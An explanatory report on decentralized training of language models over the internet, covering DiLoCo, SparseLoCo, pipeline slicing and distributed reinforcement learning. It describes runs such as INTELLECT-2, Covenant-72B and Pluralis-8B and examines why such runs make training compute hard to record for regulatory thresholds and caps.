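# Decentralized training on open-weight models and the limits of tracking its compute

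## What a compute ledger must record, and why decentralized training makes it hard

In decentralized training, many independent parties lend hardware to a single AI training run over ordinary internet connections. This concerns governments because several laws and proposals classify AI models by the amount of computation used to build them, so someone has to add it up. That is fairly easy when one company trains one model in one building, but harder when the hardware belongs to strangers and the run starts from a model that a different company gave away.

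The model INTELLECT-2 was made in this way in 2025. The Chinese technology company Alibaba had released a language model called QwQ-32B as a free download under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. The model card from Alibaba's Qwen team, *QwQ-32B* (2025), dates the release to March. By late April the startup Prime Intellect was training QwQ-32B further. Its launch post, *INTELLECT-2*, invited anyone to add hardware without asking permission, and a machine with four RTX 3090 gaming cards was enough to take part. Clark (2025), in the AI research newsletter *Import AI 409*, counted 18 distinct contributors at that point, spread over America, Australia and Northern Europe. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) later put the network at more than 800 nodes, each a single machine or cluster. The two figures come from different dates and count different things,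 and neither shows how many people ran the machines. Prime Intellect announced the finished model on 11 May in *INTELLECT-2 Release* (2025).

Contributors did only part of the work, according to *INTELLECT-2*, the technical report on the run (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025). Contributors' machines downloaded the current version of the model and generated rollouts, which are attempted answers (here to mathematics and coding problems) that a program can mark right or wrong. Validators checked that the rollouts came from the right model. A trusted central cluster then used the accepted rollouts to adjust the model and sent out the new version for the next round. The contributors' machines did about four and a half times as much computation as the central cluster.

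A language model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, and training adjusts them. If the developer publishes the weights, the model is open-weight, and anyone can download it, run it and train it further. Most of a model's knowledge comes from pre-training. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains that during pre-training, chips take in a batch of scraped internet text, improve the weights slightly to fit it, share the update with one another and go on to the next batch. Post-training comes afterwards, and either fine-tunes the model on chosen examples or uses reinforcement learning, where the model produces answers and the trainer's software reinforces the ones that score well.

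Continued training is any further pre-training or post-training of a released model, which is called the base model. The base model may already have had post-training. For example, Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2 from QwQ-32B, which Alibaba had built from its earlier Qwen 2.5 and already trained with reinforcement learning. INTELLECT-2's lineage therefore includes at least three models and the work of two organizations, not counting the volunteers.

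### Counting operations

Compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single multiplication or addition of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. A count of FLOP is easy to confuse with a speed in FLOP per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares the count to the distance a car has traveled. An Nvidia A100 chip performs up to 312 trillion operations per second, so a week at that rate comes to about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP (Heim and Koessler, *Training Compute Thresholds*, 2024).

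We can also calculate the number without looking at any chips. The calculation starts with one parameter and one token, which is a word or a piece of a word.

On the forward pass, when the model makes its prediction, the computer multiplies the parameter by an incoming number and adds the result to a running sum. That is 2 operations. On the backward pass the computer works out how to correct the model, and for this it needs two quantities at every parameter: how the error depends on the parameter itself, and how it depends on the incoming number, so that the correction can reach the layer before. Each costs another multiplication and another addition, which makes 4. The total is 6 operations per parameter per token, and for a model with N parameters trained on D tokens

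C ≈ 6ND

where C is the training compute in FLOP. The formula leaves out some smaller items, such as the step in which the model compares tokens with one another.

INTELLECT-1, Prime Intellect's earlier model, has 10 billion parameters and was trained on 1 trillion tokens, so C is 6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹², or 6 × 10²² FLOP, the figure that Epoch AI gives. About 320 A100 chips running at their full rated speed could do this in a week, but chips run slower than that in real training. At 30 percent of rated speed, the share Epoch AI assumes for a large data center, finishing in a week would take more than a thousand chips.

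In reinforcement learning, a contributor who only generates rollouts runs just forward passes, which take roughly 2 operations per parameter per token. Using the usual training figure of 6 would overstate that contributor's compute threefold.

### Why anyone would cap it

A compute cap is a legal or treaty limit on the compute used to train a model. The best-known rules so far are thresholds, which impose duties on the developers of large models but don't forbid the models. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, and a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required companies to report on models above 10²⁶ FLOP. INTELLECT-1 was trained with about 1/170 of the compute at the European threshold.

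Regulators count the operations used in training as a proxy for a model's capabilities, which are harder to measure. Heim and Koessler base the case for this proxy on scaling laws, the observed regularity that a model's prediction error falls as pre-training compute rises, and on the looser tendency for its abilities to improve as well. A developer can also estimate compute before training begins, when there is no model to test, and an outside party such as a cloud provider can check it. Because large amounts of compute are expensive, a rule based on it does not affect small laboratories.

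Compute is a rough proxy, as Heim and Koessler themselves insist. They want it to serve as a first filter that picks out models for closer examination, not to determine by itself what a developer must do. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* takes the same position and cites an estimate that better algorithms are equivalent to doubling the compute budget about every nine months. If that rate held for three years, a fixed cap would allow models that today would need sixteen times as much compute. A cap relies more heavily on the compute figure than a filter does, because exceeding it prevents a model from being built rather than prompting a closer look.

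The proxy is weakest for post-training, which is also the kind of training that strangers can most easily do on a released model. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that post-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, while fine-tuning usually uses about 1 percent of the pre-training compute. They still recommend counting only pre-training, because the scaling laws describe pre-training, post-training adds little compute, and re-measuring a model each time a downstream developer fine-tunes it would be impractical. They wrote this in May 2024, some months before the first reasoning models made reinforcement learning a much more prominent part of training, so the claim that post-training adds little compute may no longer hold, though re-measuring has, if anything, become less practical.

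### What an entry contains

A compute ledger assigns amounts of training compute to models and to the parties responsible. Because models can be built from other models, the ledger has to track lineage by linking each derived model's entry to the entry for the model it started from.

Suppose the cap is 10²⁵ FLOP and five unconnected groups take turns training a model. Each uses 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, then publishes the result for the next group to download and train further. The final model took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total, twice the cap, although each group used less than half the cap.

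Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), however, propose leaving out the compute behind open models that a developer obtains for free. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, they argue that records of where open models come from are often inconsistent and that anyone can get such models without effort. They make one exception for resources that the same developer released shortly before, and they define "developer" to include organizations in formal partnership. The five groups have no partnership, so each would start from zero under this principle. Casper and colleagues were writing about thresholds that trigger oversight, and they set aside the case of an open model that had already passed one. Starting from zero may be tolerable for such thresholds, but it appears to make a cap unworkable.

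An entry in a lineage ledger must therefore record which model the run started from, how much compute it added, who is responsible for it, and how it can be stopped. INTELLECT-2 is an easy test case because its organizer published so much about it.

The base model is easy to identify because Prime Intellect lists QwQ-32B on the model card, and the company had no obvious reason to hide it. But the organizer declared this itself, and a ledger that accepts such declarations depends on people being willing to make them.

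The amount of compute INTELLECT-2 added depends on what is counted. Jaghouar and colleagues ran trials on smaller models, then two main experiments, one with short and one with long limits on how much the model should think. During training they also discarded every group of rollouts in which all the answers had earned the same score, since such a group teaches the model nothing. Casper and colleagues would include this sort of computation, because developers could otherwise lower their totals by relabeling work as discarded. By contrast, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that estimates of training compute typically cover only the final pre-training run, and that no agreed standard exists. INTELLECT-2 consisted entirely of post-training, so under a literal reading of the usual convention it would count as adding no compute.

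Prime Intellect was the responsible party, since it designed the run, launched it and put its name on the result. Each contributor had a cryptographic address that let its holder sign messages. The system kept a shared ledger of who owned the run and what each address had contributed, but only to credit work, not for regulation. Signatures can show that two messages came from the holder of the same key, but not who that holder is or whether one person holds many keys. Casper and colleagues note in a footnote that detailed standards will still have to deal with crowdsourced development.

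A central program, the orchestrator, gave out the tasks, and the system evicted nodes that submitted bad rollouts. Prime Intellect could presumably have stopped the run by switching off the central cluster, since no contributor's machine was computing updates to the model. That ability mattered much less after 11 May, because the weights were public and anybody could use INTELLECT-2 as the base for the next run.

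### Distributed and decentralized

Much of that depended on having an organizer like Prime Intellect. People use "distributed" and "decentralized" interchangeably, so the terms can mislead readers about whether a run has such an organizer. Epoch AI, for instance, has also used "decentralized" for a single company that spreads a run over several of its own data centers.

Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, propose to keep the words apart. Distributed training, in their usage, joins physically distant pools of compute under one central coordinator. Decentralized training draws on hardware that a community provides, without a central coordinator. They arrange the possibilities by the number of parties that contribute compute and the number of places where it stands:

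| | One location | Many locations |
|---|---|---|
| **One party** | Centralized: xAI's Grok 3 | Distributed: OpenAI's GPT-4.5 |
| **Many parties** | Hypothetical, no known example | Decentralized: INTELLECT-1 |

For someone tracking compute, the number of parties matters far more than the number of sites. GPT-4.5 was trained in several data centers, but one company with its own records and a legal address can answer questions about all of them. Large companies spread training across sites mainly because it is hard to get enough electricity at one, whereas decentralized projects mostly want to build models that the big companies do not control.

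Strictly speaking, nothing yet satisfies the definition. Kryś and colleagues say that no training protocol has become fully decentralized, and their conference slides list the absence of a coordinator as "to be achieved." They say a run can still have a center if all the machines synchronize the model through a single server, or if an organizational layer tells each machine what to do and monitors it. INTELLECT-2 had both kinds of center, with one cluster computing the updates and one orchestrator assigning the work. Later runs have been more open but have still had an organizer. *Covenant-72B* (2026) reports on a 72-billion-parameter model pre-trained from the start by contributors who could join and leave during the run. *Agora* (2026) describes 40 days of open pre-training on 330 contributor nodes, mostly consumer graphics cards, alongside a small set of nodes that belonged to the operator.

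It is better to treat "decentralized" as a range, from projects with a firm organizer to projects with none. Some projects plan to become more decentralized. Jaghouar and colleagues list their system's central orchestrator as a limitation because it is a single point of failure, and they plan to replace it with a peer-to-peer design in which the machines find and direct one another. But a central orchestrator also gives regulators a place to deliver an order, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls the loss of that place the "no off-switch problem".

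Decentralized training is not happening at the frontier yet. In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralized pre-training runs had used about a thousand times less compute than the largest models of the day. But it also observes that many proposals for monitoring AI rely on decentralized runs staying far behind. Clark makes a similar point about policy in general, which tends to assume that only a very small number of organizations can gather enough compute to matter. A ledger built on that assumption lists few organizations, and they stay the same throughout a run. In decentralized training, the contributors may number in the hundreds, change from one day to the next and appear only as cryptographic addresses. The question is which of the four facts (base, amount, responsible party, means of stopping) an accountant can still establish under those conditions, and how much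 that depends on an organizer's willingness to help.

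## How scattered machines train one model over the internet

An outsider could observe a decentralized run mostly through the data that contributors' machines send each other. The volume of that data is also the main technical obstacle to such runs, and most inventions in this field aim to reduce it.

Developers usually train one model on many machines through data parallelism. Every machine holds a complete copy of the model and processes a different share of the current batch of text. It then computes a gradient, a list with one number per parameter that shows which way and how strongly to adjust that parameter. The machines average their gradients and all apply the same update, so their copies are still identical when they start the next batch.

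A gradient contains one number for each of the model's parameters, and the machines exchange gradients at every training step. Epoch AI estimates how long this would take for DeepSeek v3, a model with 671 billion parameters, over home connections that upload at 60 megabits per second (Mbps). At 32 bits per parameter, sending one gradient and receiving another would take about 8 days. DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of 63 million, which required about 235,000 updates, so the exchanges alone would take roughly 5,000 years. If each exchange had to finish within ten minutes, the largest model such a connection could handle would have about 600 million parameters.

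Data centers avoid the problem with special cabling. According to *Agora*, machines in a data center exchange tens of gigabytes per second, while the volunteers' connections it was designed for carry hundreds of megabits, around a thousand times less. Volunteers may also leave every few minutes. Standard training software fixes the list of machines at the start, and if one vanishes during an exchange, the others wait for it until the job aborts. Machines fail in data centers too. Meta's run for Llama 3 405B, on 16,384 chips, had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Meta could go back to the last saved copy each time, but a run that restarted whenever a volunteer left would hardly advance.

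### Training apart, then averaging

In 2023 Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication" training. The machines train separately for long stretches and compare results only occasionally. One round goes like this:

1. Every machine starts from the same weights, θ, and has its own share of the training data.
2. Each machine trains its copy alone for H steps, the inner steps, with an ordinary optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into changes of the weights). The copies drift apart.
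3. Each machine subtracts its new weights from the old ones. For machine m this gives Δₘ = θ − θₘ, the pseudo-gradient.
4. The machines average their pseudo-gradients.
5. A second optimizer treats the average as if it were an ordinary gradient and takes one outer step from θ. Every machine copies the result, and the next round begins.

Suppose two machines start with the same parameter at 0.50. After the inner steps, the first machine has moved it to 0.44 and the second to 0.48. The pseudo-gradients are 0.06 and 0.02, and their average is 0.04. An outer optimizer that simply subtracted this average would arrive at 0.46, which is also the average of the two copies. DiLoCo's outer optimizer adds momentum, which carries over part of the movement from earlier rounds, so a parameter that has been falling for several rounds ends up a little below 0.46. Momentum gives much better models than plain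 averaging, according to *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026).

The machines now communicate once every H steps. Epoch AI reports that the original experiments went up to 500 inner steps with only a small loss of quality, which cuts the traffic 500-fold. The result differs from ordinary training because, after the first inner step, each machine computes its gradients on weights that no other machine has. The loss of efficiency grows with the number of machines. In the DeepSeek example, a 500-fold saving turns 5,000 years into ten, which is still far too long, so the machines also have to send less each time.

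Another weakness of DiLoCo is that its traffic comes in bursts. The link is idle during the inner steps and then has to carry a whole model's worth of numbers at once. Streaming DiLoCo, a 2025 refinement, divides the weights into fragments and synchronizes them at different steps. A machine keeps training while a fragment is in transit and merges the result a few steps late, which hardly affects quality as long as the delay is short. Steady traffic presumably also looks less like a training run to someone watching the link than a burst every half hour does. DiLoCoX, another 2025 variant, similarly overlaps training and communication, and also compresses the pseudo-gradients. Its developers, quoted in the newsletter Import AI (2025), claim that it can pre-train a 107-billion-parameter model over 1 gigabit-per-second (Gbps) links 357 times faster than ordinary data parallelism would on the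 same links.

### Sending one value in 64

The contributors to Covenant-72B used SparseLoCo, which keeps DiLoCo's rounds and compresses the messages much harder. A round has 30 inner steps. Each contributor r then works out its pseudo-gradient as before,

Δᵣ = θ − θᵣ

and from it the message sᵣ that it will send:

sᵣ = Q(Top-k(β eᵣ + Δᵣ))

Here eᵣ is a backlog of changes that the contributor computed in earlier rounds and has not sent yet. The factor β, set to 0.95, shrinks the backlog slightly before the contributor adds the new pseudo-gradient to it. Top-k cuts the resulting list into chunks of 4,096 values, keeps the 64 largest in each chunk (ignoring their signs) and sets the rest to zero. Q rounds each of the 64 to 2 bits, so to one of four levels. Whatever did not go out becomes the new backlog:

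new eᵣ = β eᵣ + Δᵣ − sᵣ

Everyone then averages the messages and takes the outer step:

new θ = θ − α × (average of all sᵣ)

The step size α was 1 for most of the run. Late in training, when progress began to level off, the organizers lowered it to 0.65.

This backlog is called error feedback, and without it small but persistent changes would never be sent. Suppose a contributor wants to change a parameter by 0.010 every round, while the 64 largest values in that chunk are all above 0.030. In the first round, the contributor holds back the 0.010. The candidate value is then 0.95 × 0.010 + 0.010 = 0.0195 in the second round, about 0.029 in the third, and about 0.037 in the fourth, when it is large enough to be sent. Some information is still lost, because 5 percent of the backlog fades every round, although *Covenant-72B* describes this as aggressive compression without loss of information.

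A chunk of 4,096 values at 32 bits each takes up 131,072 bits. The contributor sends only 64 of them, each with 2 bits for its size and 12 bits for its position in the chunk, just enough to number 4,096 places. That makes 64 × 14 = 896 bits, about 146 times fewer. A more efficient code could give each position in about 7.4 bits, but the Covenant team found that the encoding caused too much overhead. For the 72.7-billion-parameter model, this compression would reduce a pseudo-gradient from about 291 GB at 32 bits to about 2 GB.

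Each contributor uploads its 2 GB file to its own cloud storage at Cloudflare, and all of them download the files that a validator has selected for the round. In each round, the chips computed for 20 minutes and everything else took an average of 70 seconds, so the chips were computing about 94.5 percent of the time. INTELLECT-1 was one-seventh the size, but its training run, which used plain DiLoCo with 8-bit numbers, took 8.3 minutes to synchronize after about 38 minutes of computing.

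This arrangement produces a file for each contributor in each round, which is useful for estimating how much compute the training used. A contributor is supposed to run 30 inner steps per round and process 192 sequences of 2,048 tokens in each step, so each file represents about 11.8 million tokens if the contributor did the work. Every participant in SparseLoCo holds the complete model, and the organizers of Covenant-72B expected each one to supply at least eight Nvidia B200s, which are data center chips.

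### Training without waiting

DiLoCo and Streaming DiLoCo keep all the machines in step, so a single slow or broken one can delay the others. In Decoupled DiLoCo, which Google presented in April 2026, groups of chips called learners each train their own copy of the model without waiting for one another. A central program called the syncer merges their updates into the official weights. Merging takes little computation, so the syncer needs only ordinary processors.

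At every step, each learner sends the syncer the number of steps it has taken and the number of tokens it has processed since its last update. When a fragment of the model is due for merging, the syncer collects that fragment from the learners that have reported. It needs only a minimum number of learners to proceed, which was one in most of the experiments. The syncer merges their versions, giving more weight to learners that have processed more tokens, and sends out the result. Learners replace their own version of the fragment whenever the merged one arrives. A learner that breaks down misses some merges and catches up later.

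Merging with whichever learner reported first harmed the model when Douillard, Rush and colleagues tried it on a mix of two generations of Google's chips, where the slowest learners ran 18 percent behind the fastest. The model's average score on image tests was 25.7, compared with 37.6 when the syncer waited for all eight learners. They then added a short grace period, in which the syncer uses time it would otherwise spend idle to let more learners report. This raised the score to 37.0 without making any learner stop.

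They also simulated hardware failures. If each chip fails once a year on average, a system of 1.2 million chips has a failure about every 26 seconds. In the simulation, ordinary data parallelism spent 58 percent of its time on useful work, even when it could continue with fewer chips after a failure, compared with 88 percent for Decoupled DiLoCo with eight learners. The team also trained models of 5 billion parameters under these conditions, and the two methods produced models that scored about the same. The million chips existed only in the simulation, and the largest model in the paper has 9 billion parameters.

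*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), Google's announcement of the method, also reports that the company trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 Gbps. In the announcement's simulation of eight data centers, ordinary data parallelism needs 198 Gbps and Decoupled DiLoCo needs 0.84 Gbps. The links in the real run were still much faster than a home connection, and one company owned everything, so this is distributed rather than decentralized training.

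Decoupled DiLoCo would make it easier to track how much training was done but harder to track the hardware used. The syncer receives a running count of tokens from every learner, which is close to what someone tracking compute would need, provided the learners report honestly (inside one company they have little reason not to). But the hardware can change from hour to hour. In one experiment, four learners ran all the time and as many as twelve more joined during simulated off-peak hours. The total compute stayed the same, and the run finished in 62 percent of the time. An inspector who counted learners when only four were running would have underestimated the peak hardware by a factor of four.

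### Giving each contributor a slice of the model

All of these methods require each participant to have enough memory for the whole model. At 32 bits per parameter, a model with 8.6 billion parameters takes up 34 GB. AdamW, the most common optimizer, stores two more numbers for every parameter, which brings the total to about 103 GB. A good consumer graphics card has 24 or 32 GB, so Pluralis Research, the company behind Agora, cuts the model into slices.

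A language model processes text in layers, one after another. Pluralis divided the 32 layers of its model, Pluralis-8B, into seven consecutive stages, with six layers in the first stage, four in each of the five middle ones and six in the last. A worker is a machine with a graphics card that holds one stage. A trainer is a machine that holds no part of the model and needs no graphics card, but has the text and knows which workers are available. A piece of text passes through the system as follows:

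1. The trainer sends the text to a worker in the first stage. The worker runs its layers and returns the activations, which are the numbers that come out of its last layer.
2. The trainer passes the activations to a worker in the second stage, and so on up to the last stage, where a worker compares the model's predictions with the real text and computes the error.
3. The trainer then visits the same workers in reverse order. Each one works out the gradient for its own layers, keeps it, and returns the numbers that the stage before it needs for the same calculation.

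Hundreds of trainers do this at once, so that no stage runs out of work. They send more text to fast workers and skip those that have stopped responding. Once a stage's workers have together processed 2,048 sequences, each updates its own copy of that stage.

A home internet connection would be too slow if the trainers sent the activations uncompressed. A sequence of 4,096 tokens, with 5,120 numbers per token, comes to 671 megabits at every boundary between stages, which takes more than three seconds to send at 200 Mbps. Snewin, in *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*, does the same calculation for an earlier Pluralis model with 7.5 billion parameters. At 100 Mbps, one transfer would take 5 seconds, and a forward pass through all the layers would take about 3 minutes. Training requires hundreds of thousands of these passes.

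Pluralis cuts the volume of data sent about 100-fold and, unlike SparseLoCo, discards nothing. Each layer of a language model adds its output to a running total, here a list of 5,120 numbers per token. Pluralis builds the layers so that every addition combines the same roughly 51 directions. Apart from a fixed part that both ends already know, the running total is then also a combination of those directions, so the receiver can rebuild all 5,120 numbers exactly from 51. This constraint makes the model less flexible, although the tests in *Agora* found no harm to training.

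Several workers hold the same stage, and their copies drift apart as they do in DiLoCo. To keep the copies close, the workers average 5 percent of the stage's weights every 20 steps, taking a different 5 percent each time, so they cover every parameter within 400 steps. The averaging runs in the background during training. This works because weights change slowly, so an average that is a few steps old is still nearly right, whereas a gradient is only good for the step that produced it.

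Pipeline training gets easier as models grow. Doubling the width of the layers doubles the traffic between stages but quadruples the computation inside each stage, which leaves more time to transfer data while the machines compute. This argument is theoretical, and it has a limit, because a very large model also needs more stages and each one adds another transfer over the internet. Still, it suggests that home connections alone won't limit this kind of training to small models.

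Pluralis's own machines together covered the entire model, although the company says that no single party ever possesses the full weights in its system. It ran the first and last stages itself and kept four of its own workers in each of the five middle stages. Outside contributors could join only those middle stages, so none of them had the full weights. Pluralis's machines also did all the averaging, and the company ran the service that controlled who could join. Pluralis acknowledges in its paper that the run was not decentralized in this respect and needed specific Pluralis machines. In a future version without them, the complete model might not exist in any one place.

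### Rollouts from many machines, updates from few

Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across machines because much of the work is generating answers, which each machine can do on its own. In INTELLECT-2, contributors' machines generated these answers, called rollouts, and a central cluster updated the model.

If rollouts and updates took turns, the machines generating answers would sit idle during each update and while downloading the new weights. Asynchronous reinforcement learning lets them keep generating answers with an older version of the model, often 2 to 5 updates behind the newest, while the new weights download over slow links. The drawback is that the answers come from a slightly different model than the one the central machines are updating. To account for this, the central machines run the answers through the current model, which adds a forward pass, as Epoch AI points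 out.

Contributors download far more data than they upload. A model with 32 billion parameters at 16 bits each is a 64 GB download, which the contributor has to repeat for every new version it uses. The contributor then uploads its answers, and one of 10,000 tokens is about 40 kilobytes of text, plus whatever the validators need to check it. The contributor also needs only enough memory to run the model, since it doesn't compute gradients or run an optimizer.

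A machine that takes part in a DiLoCo run computes gradients, so somebody who inspected its software could tell that it was training a model. A machine that writes rollouts runs the model forward and sends off the text, just as a chatbot server does when it answers a user. It becomes part of a training run only because somebody else later trains on that text. Its working hours are also a poor measure of its compute, because the chip has to read the model's weights from memory for every token and spends much of its time on that rather than on arithmetic. Generating the answers therefore takes more chip-hours than the backward pass of training, although it needs only half as many operations.

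### Starting from released weights

The equations of DiLoCo and SparseLoCo don't depend on where the initial parameters θ came from. A run can start from random numbers or a downloaded model file, and the messages between machines have the same form and size either way. The two cases differ in how much training remains and in what the released file leaves out.

A group that starts from an open-weight model can skip pre-training, which is most of the work. Covenant-72B's developers pre-trained it on 1.1 trillion tokens and then fine-tuned it into a chat model on 14.8 billion. Another group that downloaded the pre-trained version and did only the fine-tuning would need about one seventy-fifth as much training as the base model did.

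Developers usually release only the weights, without the optimizer's state or the training data. The missing state is a minor problem because training soon rebuilds it. For each parameter, AdamW stores two running averages, one of recent gradients and one of their squares. With the settings in *Covenant-72B*, the slower average keeps 95 percent of its old value at each step, so after 100 steps only 0.6 percent of the original value's contribution is left. By then, an optimizer that started empty has nearly the same averages as one that kept the original state. Agora similarly has newcomers process real text for 100 steps to bring their optimizers up to date before it counts their contributions.

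Not having the original training data is a bigger handicap. A model that trains only on new material tends to lose some of what it knew, and the usual remedy is to mix in some of the old data. The Covenant team knew what its model had already seen, and drew about 25 percent of the data for the last phase of pre-training, and 20 percent for the second stage of fine-tuning, from the same kind of web text. A group that starts from somebody else's weights has to guess what the old data was, and will probably fall back on public collections of web text.

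The learning rate determines how far the weights move at each step, and developers lower it towards the end of pre-training so that the model settles. For Covenant-72B it fell to a tenth of its peak over the main phase. At that final rate the model would hardly change, so a group that wants to continue pre-training has to raise the rate again. It has to do so gradually, because large steps with an empty optimizer can damage what the model has already learned. The Covenant team did something similar within their own run. For the last 14 billion tokens they switched to higher-quality text, warmed the learning rate up again and then lowered it quickly. An outsider would be in a worse position, without the original data or optimizer. Fine-tuning is gentler, and its peak rate for Covenant-72B was less than half the final rate of the main phase.

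DiLoCo and SparseLoCo work with any weights, but Pluralis's 100-fold compression works only if every layer keeps to the shared directions, and ordinary released models were not built that way. According to Snewin, large trained models tend towards a limited number of directions anyway, so converting one may be possible, but Pluralis trained its own model with the restriction from the start.

Post-training needs less communication than pre-training, partly because it is shorter. An average round of Covenant-72B's pre-training had about 17 contributors and covered about 200 million tokens, so the pre-training took about 5,500 rounds. At that pace, the fine-tuning would have taken 74 rounds, or a little over a day. If post-training uses only reinforcement learning, contributors don't have to exchange pseudo-gradients at all.

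The Covenant team did the fine-tuning offline, after the network's contributors had finished. Anyone with a released base model and enough chips of their own can do the same. The less training a base model still needs, the less reason there is to recruit strangers to help, and a run without them leaves no public record of contributions from which to total the compute.

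## Which runs exist and how large they could become

The largest decentralized runs so far all started from random weights. Public projects that continued training a released model have mostly done post-training, which takes much less compute. The total compute behind the largest runs is easier to estimate because there is no earlier model to look up and the organizer usually publishes the parameter and token counts used in C ≈ 6ND.

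| Run | Organizer | Date | Starting point | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Who could join |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Prime Intellect | 2024 | Random weights | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Approved contributors |
| Consilience 40B | Nous Research | 2025 | Random weights | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | Approved contributors |
| Covenant-72B | Covenant AI | March 2026 | Random weights | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | Anyone with the hardware |
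| Pluralis-8B | Pluralis Research | May–June 2026 | Random weights | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3.1 × 10²² | Anyone with the hardware |
| INTELLECT-2 | Prime Intellect | April–May 2025 | QwQ-32B | 32 billion | – | – | Anyone with the hardware |

Epoch AI calculated the FLOP for INTELLECT-1, and Pluralis measured its own run. The figures for Consilience 40B and Covenant-72B come from applying the formula to the sizes listed in *Covenant-72B*. The formula doesn't fit INTELLECT-2, whose contributors used their compute to generate answers.

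These networks are small. INTELLECT-1 had at most 14 machines contributing at a time, with a total of 112 H100 chips. Covenant-72B had at least 70 participants over the whole run, but it accepted at most 20 contributions per round and averaged 16.9. Each contributor had at least eight B200 chips, so an average round used at least 135. A B200's rated speed is a little over twice that of an H100, so the network had roughly 300 H100-equivalents (the number of H100 chips with the same throughput).

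Pluralis-8B had more machines but less compute. About 60 contributors took part at any one time, mostly with gaming cards, alongside 44 machines that Pluralis ran itself. According to *Agora*, the cards together had a rated speed of about 40,000 trillion operations per second, the same as 40 H100s. Five ordinary data center servers would have matched that. Pluralis supplied at least 30 percent of the capacity, because it alone ran the first and last stages of the model.

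### How good the models are

The Covenant team compared its finished model with two earlier decentralized models and two models of similar size trained on ordinary clusters (K2, from the open research project LLM360, and Meta's LLaMA-2-70B). The scores below are percentages of correct answers. ARC consists of school science questions, HellaSwag involves choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage, WinoGrande tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to, and MMLU is a large set of exam questions with four options each.

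| | INTELLECT-1 | Consilience 40B | Covenant-72B | K2 (65B) | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP (6ND) | 6 × 10²² | 2.9 × 10²³ | 4.8 × 10²³ | 5.5 × 10²³ | 8.4 × 10²³ |
| ARC-Challenge | 44.8 | 31.1 | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| ARC-Easy | 71.8 | 55.8 | 80.9 | 76.0 | 79.6 |
| HellaSwag | 70.3 | 63.7 | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| WinoGrande | 63.3 | 57.0 | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |
| MMLU | 32.7 | 24.2 | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |

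K2 is the better comparison, since its training used only slightly more compute than Covenant-72B's. Covenant-72B scores higher on the science and exam questions and slightly lower on the rest. The Covenant team suspects that the lower scores come from differences in data and training recipe rather than from the slow connections, but those differences could also account for the higher scores. In the last phase of pre-training, 27 percent of the text consisted of instructions and answers, and the team found that this phase raised scores on the harder tests and slightly lowered them on some of the easier ones.

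The 2026 model's match with LLaMA-2-70B on 57 percent of the compute is weak evidence that decentralized training is efficient. LLaMA-2 dates from 2023, and developers have since become much better at selecting training text. Decentralization may have reduced the newer model's efficiency, and better data may have made up for the loss. Nobody has trained the same 72-billion-parameter model on the same data in a single cluster, so we don't know how much efficiency was lost.

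Consilience 40B scored below INTELLECT-1 on all five of these tests, and on the two others that the Covenant team ran, although it was trained with almost five times as much compute. Its MMLU score is no better than guessing. The team tested a checkpoint from the first run of a project that was still under way, so a later version may well do better. Still, ranking these two models by FLOP would have put them in the wrong order. INTELLECT-1 did about as well as expected for its compute. Epoch AI puts it level with Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a much smaller model that Alibaba trained around the same time with similar compute.

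The results for the fine-tuned chat versions are more uneven. Covenant-72B's chat model scored 64.7 on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions exactly, against 45.5 for K2's and 40.7 for LLaMA-2-70B's. It also did best on the competition problems in MATH. But it solved 63.9 percent of the school word problems in GSM8K, while K2's solved 79.0 percent. These differences probably reflect the fine-tuning data more than decentralization, since the team did the fine-tuning offline.

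Pluralis judged its model by training loss, the average error in predicting the next token, rather than by tests of this kind. The loss ended at 2.41. The company also trained the same model on a dedicated cluster for a bit less than half as many steps, and the loss there was slightly lower at the same points in training. The cluster run used the same compressed layers and partial averaging, so the comparison isolates the effect of unreliable contributors fairly well, but it doesn't measure how the compression itself affected the loss. The learning-rate schedule was planned for 154,900 steps, but the decentralized run stopped after 60,000, when the rate was still well above its planned final value. The model would probably have improved further if Pluralis had lowered the rate.

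Pluralis-8B also used its chips less efficiently than a comparable H100 cluster. It processed 4.2 tokens for every trillion operations its hardware could in theory have performed, which is 63 percent of what the cluster achieves. Estimating the run's compute from its hardware alone, assuming normal data center efficiency, would have given a figure more than 50 percent too high.

### Runs that continued a released model

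INTELLECT-2 is the largest decentralized reinforcement learning run that Epoch AI found, but it may not have improved its base model, QwQ-32B. Kryś and colleagues cite a benchmarking study by Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) in which INTELLECT-2 seems to do worse than the base model. They add that it is unclear whether the decentralized procedure caused this or whether reinforcement learning studies in general have methodological flaws. The second explanation seems at least as likely. A single cluster computed all of INTELLECT-2's updates, so slow links could have hurt the model only through rollouts from slightly outdated weights. Alibaba had also already trained QwQ-32B with reinforcement learning, which probably left less room for improvement.

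Prime Intellect trained its next model, INTELLECT-3, in a larger post-training run, but that run was centralized. Epoch AI thinks its success prepares the way for larger decentralized runs. The choice to centralize could equally mean that Prime Intellect found one cluster more practical once it wanted a good model rather than a demonstration.

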